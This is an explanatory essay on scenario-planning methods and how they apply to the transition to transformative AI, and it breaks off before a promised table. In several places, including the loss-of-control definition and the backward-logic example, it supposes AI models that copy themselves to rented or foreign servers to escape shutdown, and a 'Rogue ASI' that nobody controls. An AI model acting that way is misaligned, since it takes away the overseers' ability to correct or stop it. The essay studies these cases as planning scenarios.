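# Choosing a Scenario Method for the Transition to Transformative AI: Intuitive Logics, La Prospective and Probabilistic Modified Trends

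## What scenarios are for and where the three schools came from

Scenario planning is a family of methods for preparing for a future that nobody can forecast well. A planning team writes several accounts of how events could go, instead of one prediction, and works out what it would do in each. Defence analysts in the United States and public planners in France built the modern versions in the 1950s and 1960s. Shell and other large companies adopted them in the 1970s, and governments now apply them to artificial intelligence. The UK Government Office for Science, for example, has published five scenarios for 2030, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn".

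Planners disagree about how to write scenarios. Intuitive logics, the school associated with Shell, builds a few plausible stories in workshops. La Prospective, the French school, formally analyses variables and actors and helps clients choose a future to work towards. Probabilistic modified trends extrapolates from data, then adjusts the trend for events that might change it. Each school grew out of a particular kind of problem, none of which was much like AI.

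### Terms

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) counted the vocabulary of 77 published definitions and found a good deal of agreement, although writers on the subject have complained for decades that nobody agrees what the word means. The definitions describe a possible, internally consistent narrative about the future and the outside forces that shape it, which belongs to a set of meaningfully different scenarios. The sample came mostly from writers on intuitive logics, so some of the agreement is within one school.

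A scenario set is a group of scenarios that a team prepares together as alternatives to one another. Planners use a set because people tend to treat a single scenario, however good, as a forecast.

Writers do disagree about whether a scenario is a chain of events or a snapshot of the world at a target date, a distinction Bradfield (2012) draws in *Scenario success criteria*. A snapshot of 2032 in which one company runs all the most capable AI systems shows a ministry what it would face, but not when it could still have acted.

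A driver is a factor whose value distinguishes one scenario from another. For example, whether AI systems automate AI research is a driver if they do so in some scenarios but not in others. Pierre Wack, who led the early scenario work at Shell, separated drivers from predetermined elements, which are developments so far along that they belong in every scenario, as a data centre under construction could be.

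Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The research group Convergence Analysis reviewed earlier definitions and settled on AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This definition depends on a system's effects rather than its capabilities. A narrow system that remade energy production would qualify, but one that outperformed every human expert would not if it never left the laboratory. A system can therefore be invented long before it transforms society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, reports the median answers of AI researchers in a 2023 survey: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts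 are old for the field, but the 69-year gap between them suggests that two scenario sets that both include "transformative AI by 2035" may concern different events.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down important AI systems. It can happen suddenly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. It can also happen gradually, as firms and ministries hand decisions to AI systems until taking them back is so difficult that no one will do it. Scenario writers can easily miss the gradual kind. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear trigger events, because a trigger defines when a crisis begins and where a government could step in, but this preference favours sudden cases.

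### Plausible and probable

A scenario is plausible if a reader who knows the subject can follow the causes from step to step and finds none of them absurd. It is probable if it has a good chance of happening. Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, though it may well make the story easier to believe. If a scenario requires four independent drivers to take their likelier values, and each has a 70 per cent chance of doing so, the whole combination has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

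In a 1967 passage that Bradfield quotes, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected history to produce scenarios that most observers would find implausible beforehand and sometimes even in retrospect.

Likelihood is a poor filter for deciding what deserves preparation. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors expect less than once in 100,000 years. They argue that these rules exclude the unfamiliar risks that advanced AI may bring. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and inadequately prepared for, much as defence staffs plan for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The schools disagree on the separate question of whether a finished set of scenarios should include probabilities.

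### What planners do with a set

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, list three common objectives of scenario work: understanding how events cause one another, challenging conventional thinking, and evaluating strategy. It helps a government preparing for AI to ask more specifically how the scenarios will be used. They might be used to test a policy, plan for a contingency, watch for early warnings or change minds, and a set that suits one of these uses may be poor for another.

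A team tests a policy against every scenario and looks for the ones in which it fails. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal as a strategy that performs acceptably whatever happens. The scenarios therefore need to differ widely, because a policy that works in four similar futures may still fail in a different one.

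Contingency planning takes one event and sets out who would do what if it happened. For the model that copies itself onto rented servers, Mengesha and colleagues ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Planners can answer these questions without estimating when the event will happen or how likely it is. The danger is that they prepare too narrowly for the details of the scenario. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate infection spreading through people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. An unbalanced set of scenarios can also skew preparations. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and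 the list gave too much weight to terrorism as a result.

For early warning, a team picks developments that would show which scenario is coming true and decides beforehand how it will respond to them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI, which are systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. They think either would require revising the assumptions behind slower scenarios. Chains of events serve this purpose much better than snapshots, which don't include the developments along the way.

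Wack cared most about changing minds. He wanted managers to "question their own model of reality and change it when necessary", a line that Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, treats as the key to scenario work. The audience matters as much as the subject, since a scenario will not change readers' minds if they already believe it or find it absurd. There is little evidence that scenarios do change minds. Bradfield, a practitioner himself, concludes that most of the literature consists of practitioners' anecdotes and that few empirical studies have checked whether scenario projects deliver the benefits their advocates describe.

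### Kahn, Wack and the refusal of probabilities

The American branch began after the Second World War, when the US Department of Defense had to decide which weapons to develop without knowing whether they would work, what the political situation would be or what other countries were building. RAND, which grew out of a joint project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company, studied the problem using computers, game theory and simulated war games. Kahn began writing scenarios there in the 1950s. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Kahn insisted that the paths were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them. He took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, which had by then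 replaced it with "screenplay".

In 1961 Kahn left RAND and set up the Hudson Institute, where two company planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Wack of Shell, sought him out. Wack first tested scenarios in France and was disappointed because Shell learned nothing new from them. A later round, which reached Shell's senior management in 1972, identified a coming scarcity of oil and a sharp rise in prices. Prices did rise sharply in 1973, which established the method's reputation. Surveys that Bradfield cites found that the number of US companies using scenarios doubled in the two years after the first oil crisis, and that 46 per cent of the Fortune 1000 industrial firms used them by 1981.

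Kahn's scenarios at RAND were paths, but Wack, at Shell, and Wilson wrote about alternative end states and paid less attention to the steps that led there. Wack also left out probabilities because he thought they made scenarios look like the forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. Wilson had used probabilities at General Electric but stopped after he joined the consultants at SRI International. Peter Schwartz learnt the method at SRI and Shell, co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988, and spread the approach through his book *The Art of the Long View*.

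Ted Newland, Wack's main associate, told Millett that the Shell scenarios depended so heavily on the team's experience of oil that he did not see how other kinds of business could use the method. Other businesses used it anyway, but no workshop on transformative AI can draw on comparable experience.

### Gordon and Helmer's numbers

Both sides of the American argument over probabilities came from RAND. Two of Kahn's colleagues there, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, favoured using them. In 1966 they developed cross-impact analysis, which estimates how the occurrence of one event changes the probability of others, as a forecasting game for Kaiser Aluminum. Trend-impact analysis followed in the early 1970s, mainly at Gordon's firm, the Futures Group. It adjusts a baseline extrapolation for the estimated effects of unprecedented events, which conventional forecasts ignored. Both techniques began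 as forecasting tools, but they count as scenario methods because they yield a range of futures, to which a writer can add judgement and narrative.

### Berger, Godet and the chosen future

In France, scenarios were developed for public planning. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Études Prospectives in the 1950s, reportedly because conventional forecasting had repeatedly failed in France. He believed that people make the future rather than merely wait for it, and he wanted scenarios to give policy-makers a positive image to act on. Pierre Massé brought the approach into national economic planning in the 1960s, and the state's regional planning office applied it to the future of French regions.

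Michel Godet developed the technical side of La Prospective from the mid-1970s. His methods include morphological analysis, in which analysts list every combination of driver values and strike out those they judge inconsistent, and computer programs for finding the key variables, studying the actors' strategies and estimating the probability of scenarios. Bradfield therefore describes the school as a blend of the two American schools. A planner who chooses it still faces the dispute over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

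### Three schools, or two, or ten

In *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005) sorted scenario methods into three main schools. Crawford sums up their differences as plausibility, preference and probability.

| School | Where it began | Main figures | What it looks for in a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | Defence planning at RAND, then corporate planning at Shell | Kahn, Wack, Schwartz | Plausibility |
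| La Prospective | French public planning | Berger, Massé, Godet | A future its users prefer and can work towards |
| Probabilistic modified trends | Forecasting at RAND and the Futures Group | Gordon, Helmer | An estimated probability |

Other authors classify scenario methods differently. William Huss and Edward Honton (1987) also counted three schools, but they treated trend-impact and cross-impact analysis as separate schools and left out the French one. Ghazinoory, Golkar and colleagues, in *Scenario Planning Evolution in Two Parallel Paths* (2026), compare only the Shell and French traditions, which they see as different ways of thinking about the future and not just different techniques. Thomas Chermack lists ten schools, several of them variants of the main three. Peter Bishop and colleagues, in *The current state of scenario development* (2007), count more than two dozen techniques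 and regret that most practitioners know only the Shell one. The three-way division is the most useful for choosing a method because it follows the question a client brings, whether that is what could happen, what we want to happen or what will probably happen.

### Why AI strains all three

All three schools rely on evidence from the past. Intuitive logics needs history to identify predetermined elements. La Prospective needs actors whose aims and resources analysts can describe, and probabilistic modified trends needs a data series to extend and some basis for estimating the chance of each event. For transformative AI, the record is short. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, point out that nobody can score forecasters on the arrival of human-level general AI, because it is a one-time event without resolved forecasts.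 They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. They do think some inputs, including trends in computing power and investment, have real predictive value. Extrapolation is therefore of some use for inputs, but becomes less useful as the question shifts to their effects on society.

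Unlike oil, AI can also speed up its own development. If AI systems do AI research, each advance may hasten the next, and a curve fitted to past progress is no longer a safe baseline. Drivers that a workshop treats as independent may also start to move together. For example, a developer that automates its research first could pull away from its rivals. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, even modest early automation produces substantial acceleration, provided that AI eventually automates most of the mental work in research. Sarma and colleagues present a good objection, which is that more automation may simply be needed to keep up the present pace. In that case, a rising share of automated research would not be a sign of take-off. Some feedback already exists, since OpenAI described a model it released in February 2026 as its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". The strength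 of that feedback is much harder to establish, so a scenario set should probably allow for more than one answer.

Scenarios can change the events they describe. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a roadmap for the industry. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to its pace. A published scenario in which one laboratory races ahead might likewise persuade investors to fund the race, or a government to slow it down. This is least of a problem for La Prospective, because Berger wanted scenarios to influence decisions, although rival states and companies can draw opposite lessons from the same document. It complicates the probabilistic school's work, because publication may alter the probabilities being estimated. It also makes intuitive logics scenarios harder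 to judge afterwards, because a warning that worked can look as if it was wrong.

### A small AI question

A hypothetical government unit asks in late 2026 what it should prepare for by 2032. Its analysis uses four drivers, each of which is either yes or no at the end of 2032.

| Driver | Statement | Counts as yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI research is automated | AI systems do more than half of the research at the leading developers |
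| Concentration | Development is concentrated in one developer | No rival is within a year of the leader's most capable systems |
| Alignment | A reliable alignment method exists | Outside experts can confirm that the method makes the most capable systems pursue the goals their developers intend |
| Agreement | A binding international agreement limits frontier development | The agreement is in force and covers the states that host the leading developers |

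Four drivers with two possible values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In one of them, AI research is automated, a single developer leads, no reliable alignment method exists and no agreement is in force. If an agreement were in force and the other three values stayed the same, the unit's job would change to enforcing that agreement on one company.

Mengesha and colleagues built their scenario library in a similar way. They took three yes-or-no dimensions, which give eight combinations, and looked for a scenario for each combination within each of four threat classes: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. They admit that fixing the dimensions in advance does not remove bias, but it does let others see it.

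The unit in this example is fictional, and the thresholds are conventions. Only the first threshold has a source, which is the trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose. The four drivers leave out a great deal, including war, public opinion and the free release of powerful models. The 16 combinations are not equally likely, and some may be internally inconsistent. None of them is a scenario yet, because four answers contain no causes, dates or actors. Loss of control is deliberately not a driver, because it is an outcome that several of the combinations might lead to, suddenly in some and gradually in others. The unit would have to work out which.

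## Building scenarios by intuitive logics

Intuitive logics is essentially a way of running a workshop. A group of managers or officials, usually from one organisation and with an outside facilitator, starts with a question that matters to it and ends with a few stories about the outside world, most often four. There is no official procedure, and in their 2019 review of the school, Wright and colleagues mention published versions ranging from five steps to fifteen or more. Elsewhere they call an eight-stage version standard, and the government unit with its question about 2032 can go through those stages in order.

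### From a question to two axes

The group begins by settling its agenda, which covers the issue, the timescale and how it will work. If the issue is as broad as "the future of AI", the group has no basis for ranking uncertainties by importance, whereas "what should we prepare for by 2032?" at least points towards things a government might do. The timescale can also be too short. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that Shell's 1965 planning system covered only six years, which the company soon found inadequate for oil projects with long lead times. By convention, the organisation running the exercise does not appear in its own scenarios, because they describe the world it will have to cope with. This is awkward for the unit if its government would help to negotiate an international agreement on frontier AI, because the agreement would then be partly a choice and not only an uncertainty.

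Participants next list driving forces, first alone and then together. They write each force on a sticky note, and one exercise can produce more than a hundred. Facilitators prompt them with headings such as politics, economics, society, technology, the environment and law. Writing alone gives quieter people a chance to contribute, but everyone may still list whatever has recently been in the news. More ambitious workshops invite what the school calls "remarkable people", outsiders with expert or unorthodox views, who may name forces that the other participants have missed.

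Next the group sorts the notes into clusters and names each cluster. In an example from Wright and colleagues, notes on interest rates, land zoning, developers' interest and demand for rental property became "level of growth in inner city housing". The unit might put export controls on chips, the cost of training, competition law and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under "concentration". Export controls may widen the gap between rivals while stolen weights close it, and a group that then talks only about "concentration" may forget that these factors can have opposite effects.

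For each cluster, the group describes two extreme outcomes that it finds plausible, without estimating how likely they are. Derbyshire, whose argument Wright and colleagues summarise, justifies this practice with the work of the economist Shackle. Shackle argued that people facing a unique event can never list all the possible outcomes, and should therefore judge each one by how hard it is to believe. Because the probabilities of a complete list of outcomes must add up to one, a new outcome takes probability from the others. Degrees of disbelief have no fixed total, so the group can add an outcome without finding the earlier ones less credible. In practice, though, the group decides by agreement what is plausible, and it may drop an outcome simply because nobody senior will defend it.

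The group now places every cluster on a chart of impact against predictability, and picks the two that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty as the axes. The unit's four drivers make six possible pairs, and different groups might choose differently. Competition lawyers might pick concentration, for example, while machine-learning researchers might pick alignment. Combining the extremes of the two axes then gives the frame for four scenarios. The frame is weak if the axes tend to move together, as automation and concentration might, because it would then be hard to write a convincing scenario in which research is automated but rivals remain close.

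### Stories and strategies

In the last two stages, the group drafts a broad description of each scenario, then splits into four sub-groups to write the storylines. A storyline needs key events, their order and the reasons each leads to the next. Writers naturally work forwards from the present, using causes they already know, and Wright and colleagues think the results tend to be plausible but not very surprising. A vivid story can also make its writers too confident that it will happen.

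The group then tests its strategies against the stories. It draws a table with the scenarios along the top and the strategies down the side, and in the basic method it fills each cell with a tick or a cross. This is quick, but it hides trade-offs. If a strategy improves security by giving one company a monopoly, the defence ministry might give it a tick and the competition authority a cross. Goodwin and Wright proposed scoring each strategy on every objective in every scenario, and weighting the objectives. Wright and Cairns later suggested replacing the scores with simple rankings. For each objective, the group ranks every pairing of strategy and scenario, and then it adds up each strategy's ranks. With three strategies and four scenarios, it has to rank 12 pairings per objective, which is manageable, although a plain sum treats all the objectives as equally important.

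A scenario project may change nothing even when the right people take part. Wright and colleagues describe a project in which senior people from several organisations accepted personal responsibility for a shared list of actions. Months later, there was little or no evidence that they had followed it up.

### Four scenarios for 2032

Suppose the unit's group chooses research automation and concentration as its axes. Both matter a great deal and are hard to predict. The axes fix two of the four drivers in each quadrant, and the writers decide the other two as they draft the scenarios.

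| Scenario | Automation (axis) | Concentration (axis) | Alignment (writer's choice) | Agreement (writer's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway leader | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Crowded race | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Quiet monopoly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many hands | No | No | Yes | No |

The storyline for "Runaway leader" might begin in 2028, when one company's AI systems take over most of its research. By 2030 its nearest rival is more than a year behind. Outside experts cannot confirm what goals the newest systems pursue, but the company deploys them anyway because its investors expect it to. The states that might have restrained it never finish negotiating a treaty.

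The writer could just as well have let the experts succeed. The company would then control extremely capable systems that did what it intended, and the government would worry about who gave the orders instead of whether the systems followed them. Both versions belong in the same quadrant, and nothing in the eight stages requires the writer to explain the choice between them. The choice also affects the strategy test, where an option such as running public services on the leading developer's systems should get a cross in the story as written but might well get a tick in the other version.

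Each quadrant contains four combinations of alignment and agreement, so the finished set shows 4 of the 16 combinations. The same two axes allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different sets. In this one, alignment fails whenever AI automates research and succeeds otherwise. A minister who read the four stories would probably conclude that slower research makes AI safe. The group never discussed that claim. It resulted from four separate decisions about what would make a good story, and the set omits all eight combinations that contradict it.

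Making alignment an axis would fix this problem, but the scenario writer would then have to decide how automation or concentration turns out. The problem also grows quickly with the number of drivers. With ten yes-or-no drivers, a two-axis matrix shows 4 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

### What Shell's planners saw coming

*The Current state of scenario development* credits Wack with creating the matrix approach at Shell in the 1970s, but by his own account he came to see such exercises as a first step towards scenarios that managers could use. He began with a two-by-two matrix in the French trial of 1970, which crossed the availability of natural gas (large or small) with France's oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). It gave him only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions".

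Shell's planners wrote four scenarios in 1971: one with no surprises, one in which producer governments tripled their tax on oil, one with low economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear energy grew at the expense of oil. In all four, producer governments took more money when the Teheran price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. Wack thought the set was reasonably well designed, since it covered a wide span and each scenario was internally consistent, but top managers could not use it.

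The planners made more progress when they studied the actors. They used a two-by-two here as well, but to understand the oil exporters' motives rather than to generate stories. They sorted the countries by the size of their reserves and by their capacity to spend oil revenue productively, and found that none had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would earn more than it could usefully spend if it pumped as much as the oil companies wanted, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Meanwhile, demand was climbing, by some 20 per cent a year in Japan. The planners concluded that a sellers' market was coming whatever else happened.

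The 1972 set contained six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with it. The planners wrote the B family largely to discredit it, by spelling out what would have to happen for the industry to keep expanding as before. One B scenario, which they called "three miracles", required huge oil finds in every region at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves for the consumer's benefit, and no wars, accidents or peaks in demand. The aim was partly to persuade, as Shell had brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the attention of its most senior executives, according to Harvard Business Review (2013). He got it, but he estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios.

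In 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain, but they did not claim to know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how the players would react. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. The disruption came that autumn, after the Arab oil embargo and about two years earlier than in the 1972 scenarios.

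They also underestimated the size of the price rise. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, quotes the figures from Shell's internal books. In a January 1971 paper, the highest oil price envisaged for 1975 was $2.75 a barrel. The highest scenario in the January 1973 book, "Energy Crisis", reached only $6.15. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls telling its chairman to expect $10 to $12, and says the actual rise was in line with this. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, credit one of the scenarios with anticipating a tripling of prices. The planners had the direction right, and a manager who had prepared for $6 was better placed than one who had prepared for $3.

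Jefferson also records a case in which acting on a scenario turned out badly. Work on the coal and nuclear scenario led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business, in 1973. Gulf bought back Shell's share in 1981, after Shell concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably.

Wack and Jefferson disagree about when the scenarios first used "the rapids", an image of the turbulence ahead. The date affects how much credit the exercise deserves. Wack places the term in the 1973 scenarios. Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined it and that it first appeared in the October 1974 book, a year after the crisis began. The January 1973 book did warn of breaks in oil prices and supply before 1980. But Wack was writing about his own success twelve years later, and some of the clarity in his account may be hindsight.

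In both men's accounts, Shell's foresight came from several years of work on what each exporter wanted and could afford, and owed little to the choice of axes. A one-day workshop leaves out that kind of work. Putting the results to use took even longer. Schoemaker and Phadnis say that scenario planning became established at Shell only after the company had trained and coordinated its staff and redesigned its whole planning system. According to the magazine strategy+business, most companies find it hard to make real decisions from the stories they imagine.

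### Too few axes, and the wrong people in the room

The main criticism of the standard method is that two axes are too few and that the choice of axes depends on who takes part. Wright and colleagues note that the basic method does nothing to offset differences in status, so junior participants may keep quiet about opinions their seniors would dislike. A less obvious weakness, they add, is that each scenario follows one chain of causes to one future, although many chains could lead there. A unit that watches for the opening events of the "Runaway leader" scenario may miss a developer that gets just as far ahead by buying its rivals.

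One reply to the critics is that they, and many users, take the matrix too literally. In *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson distinguish between interpreting it as a grid and as frames, and find both interpretations in use within intuitive logics. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, teaches something close to the grid. Its guide crosses the pace of technological adoption with social cohesion and turns each quadrant into one scenario, such as "a thriving, inclusive digital society". If the unit treated its axes as frames instead, it could use them to start a debate about what belongs in each corner, write two stories for "Runaway leader" and then try a different pair of axes. That would make explicit how the scenarios treat alignment. It would not tell the unit which stories to keep, and a group that wants four scenarios in one afternoon will probably go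 back to the grid.

Another reply is to start from outcomes and work backwards. In the backward logic method, which Wright and colleagues describe, a team names the organisation's objectives, imagines extreme success and extreme failure for each, and traces the causes that could produce them. It then asks whether the extremes could plausibly go further. If they could, the team traces the causes again, and if not, it writes down why. One of the unit's objectives might be that the state can order any AI system in the country to stop. Extreme failure would be an order that nobody can carry out. The team might trace this to a model that has copied itself to servers abroad, but also to hospitals that can no longer treat patients without the system. The hospital case requires neither automated research nor a dominant developer, so a writer filling in the four quadrants could easily have missed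 it. It also suggests monitoring whether hospitals still practise working without AI.

Derbyshire and Wright want a fuller analysis of causes, using Aristotle's four kinds. In the standard method, a team looks for efficient causes, in which one event brings about the next. It should also look for material causes, which produce a step change, as cold turns water into ice. Formal causes are the laws and structures that help or hinder action, and final causes are the aims of people with the power to act. In "Runaway leader", the efficient cause is the company's decision to hand its research to AI systems. The material cause might be the point at which those systems stop waiting for people to check each experiment, a formal cause could be merger law, and a final cause could be the founders' wish to be first. These causes can block one another. For example, if a court broke up the company in 2029,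 the same events would end in "Crowded race".

Facilitators can organise disagreement among participants. Each sub-group presents its scenario, the others attack it or propose different developments, and the sub-group then revises it. In 1989, Schweiger and colleagues compared this kind of structured conflict with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Participants rated the conflict methods higher for the quality of the outcome and for how well they questioned assumptions, but it is not clear from these ratings that the decisions were better. Attacking the scenarios helps less when everyone shares the same assumption, so Wright and colleagues want each sub-group to be as mixed as possible and suggest also asking outside stakeholders to criticise the scenarios.

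### The Ottawa workshop

A Canadian exercise shows how a government can adapt the method to AI. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports the results.

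The organisers worked with three uncertainties. AI capabilities could follow any of five paths by 2030, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. AI systems could be controllable or uncontrollable. The frontier could have many developers, two main rivals or a single leader. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the organisers selected five scenarios:

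- **AI Stall**: capabilities barely advance, but people come to use AI widely and control it better.
- **Precarious Precipice**: AI is very capable and mostly controllable, and may be one breakthrough away from human-level general AI.
- **Hypercompetition**: two or more companies or states control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower**: a single company or state controls the only one.
- **Rogue ASI**: nobody controls the superintelligent system or systems.

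Cass-Beggs and da Mota give reasons for their choice of scenarios, unlike the storyteller in a two-by-two. They favoured extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They left out human-level AI as a separate case because they expect superintelligence to follow it almost at once. They paired slower progress with controllable systems because less capable AI seems easier to control. Giving these reasons is an advantage because readers can dispute them. However, the pairing of slower progress with control gives the set the same pattern as the unit's four stories, in which AI escapes control outright only when progress is fastest. The discussion of Precarious Precipice does include a slow loss of human influence through heavy reliance on AI.

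The exercise mostly follows intuitive logics: it was a workshop that produced a few contrasting stories and assigned them no probabilities. However, the participants received the uncertainties and scenarios beforehand in a background paper, so they did not cluster forces or choose axes, which is normally the group's hardest thinking. They spent the day on implications and policy instead. Listing all the combinations before choosing among them is closer to morphological analysis. The organisers also did not insist on plausibility. They call the assumption behind AI Stall highly unrealistic, and say the same of human control over superintelligence, on which both Hypercompetition and Hyperpower depend. They kept those two because some companies and policymakers are aiming for such an outcome. Three of the five scenarios are therefore thought experiments, and the set does not represent a range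 of likely futures.

The report sorts policies into "no regrets" actions, which should help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Whistleblower protection and incident monitoring are "no regrets" actions, while the ability to prevent the creation of superintelligence anywhere in the world is a "necessary bet". Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both kinds now. They do not publish a table testing each policy against each scenario, which would have helped with at least one policy. They class encouraging the widespread adoption of reliable AI tools as "no regrets", yet one of the dangers in Precarious Precipice is that people adopt AI so extensively that they lose their say in decisions.

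The report also gives unusually direct evidence of how much a workshop's conclusions depend on who takes part. Participants discussed two versions of the Hyperpower scenario, with the same technical assumptions but a different country in control. When the United States had the only superintelligence, they debated how many of the world's problems it might solve, as well as the risks of tyranny and nuclear war. They identified no benefits in the version where China had it, which some called "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several explained that the United States was Canada's ally. That may be a sound reason for a Canadian official to fear one version more than the other, but a similar workshop in Beijing would presumably have reached the opposite conclusion.

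## Building scenarios by La Prospective

Michel Godet objects that the two-axis matrix leaves out too much. In *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, a handbook of the French school's tools, Godet, Monti and colleagues (2000) consider four scenarios built from two hypotheses too few. They recommend four to six hypotheses, because with more than that people lose track of the combinations. They respect Peter Schwartz's work, but think it takes a mind as brilliant as his to build scenarios without techniques, and that nobody else can reproduce the result.

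La Prospective divides the work into parts and provides a tool for each. The arithmetic is easy enough that a small team could do most of it on paper, but interpreting the results is harder.

### A future that is partly chosen

Berger believed that people make the future, and this leads Godet and colleagues to call every form of prediction an imposture. But people do not have equal power to make the future, which Ghazinoory and colleagues list among the principles Godet set out in 1981.

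The handbook describes four attitudes to change. The ostrich suffers change, the firefighter reacts once it has begun, the insurer prepares for foreseeable changes, and the conspirator tries to bring about the changes he wants. Godet and colleagues advise decision-makers to divide any plan into three columns, for reacting to change, preparing for it and provoking it, and to leave no column nearly empty.

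This helps the government unit, whose possible part in negotiating an agreement was hard to fit into intuitive logics. In La Prospective, the unit can ask who is able to change each driver. A leading developer largely decides how much of its research to hand over to AI systems, while the unit can prepare for this automation or perhaps regulate it. A state that hosts a leading developer can offer to negotiate an agreement or refuse, while a small state that hosts none has much less say. Alignment is different because nobody can get a reliable method just by deciding to have one. Companies and states can only fund the research and hold back deployment until it succeeds.

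La Prospective risks wishful thinking, so Godet and colleagues separate an exploratory phase, for studying what could happen, from a later phase in which the client asks what it can do, what it will do and how. They do not say whose wishes should count when different parties' wishes conflict. Two rival states may each prefer a future in which the other has fallen behind, and a scenario that one works towards is then a threat for the other to prepare against.

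Another of the school's beliefs fits AI less well. Godet and colleagues hold that the world changes but its problems remain, and that every generation overestimates how fast things are changing, particularly because of new technology. Their examples include energy, the French post office and air traffic around Paris. The unit can't assume this, because automated research could make change much faster.

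### Nine steps and five tools

The full sequence has nine steps. The team defines the problem, assesses the organisation's skills, identifies the key variables and studies the actors who control them. It then consults experts to find the most probable scenarios, lists options that fit both the organisation and those scenarios, and evaluates the options. Finally, the leadership chooses a strategy and carries it out, while the team watches for developments that would require it to study the actors again.

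| Tool | What the team puts in | What it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| MICMAC | A list of variables and a score for the influence of each on every other | A ranking of the variables by influence and by dependence |
| MACTOR | The actors' positions on a set of objectives, and their means of pressure on one another | Possible alliances and conflicts, weighted by power |
| MORPHOL | The possible values of each component, and rules for excluding combinations | A shorter list of combinations |
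| SMIC | Experts' probabilities for five or six hypotheses, alone and given one another | A consistent probability for every combination |
| MULTIPOL | Options, criteria and several ways of weighting the criteria | A score for each option under each weighting |

Few teams complete the whole sequence, mainly for lack of time. Godet and colleagues think 12 to 18 months is not unusual for the scenario method alone. The OECD's Interfutures team worked for three years in the 1970s, and its leaders said they still ran out of time to make full use of their scenarios. If the unit started in late 2026 and took 18 months, a quarter of the period it was asked about would be over before it finished. A study also rarely continues after the person who started it leaves, and such departures are common in government.

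But teams can use the tools separately. In 1994, the insurer Axa France built scenarios for 2005 with its chief executives in about six meetings. It skipped MICMAC and MACTOR and used workshops, morphological analysis and SMIC. Axa then sent its subsidiaries one main scenario with some alternative hypotheses, which is close to the single forecast that Wack wanted managers to stop relying on.

### Which drivers move the others

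La Prospective uses structural analysis to find the variables that matter most. Godet developed MICMAC, a method for ranking these variables, with Jean-Claude Duperrin at the French atomic energy commission between 1972 and 1974. Their *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système* applied this kind of ranking to nuclear energy and its place in society.

A group of about a dozen people lists up to 70 or 80 variables and agrees on a definition of each. For every ordered pair, the group then asks whether the first variable directly influences the second. It scores the influence as 0 for none, 1 for weak, 2 for medium or 3 for strong, with a separate code for influence that is only potential. With 70 variables, there are 70 × 69 = 4,830 questions, which take two or three days to answer.

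The unit has only four drivers, so its group has 12 questions to answer. Suppose the group agrees on the scores below, where each row shows one driver's influence on the others.

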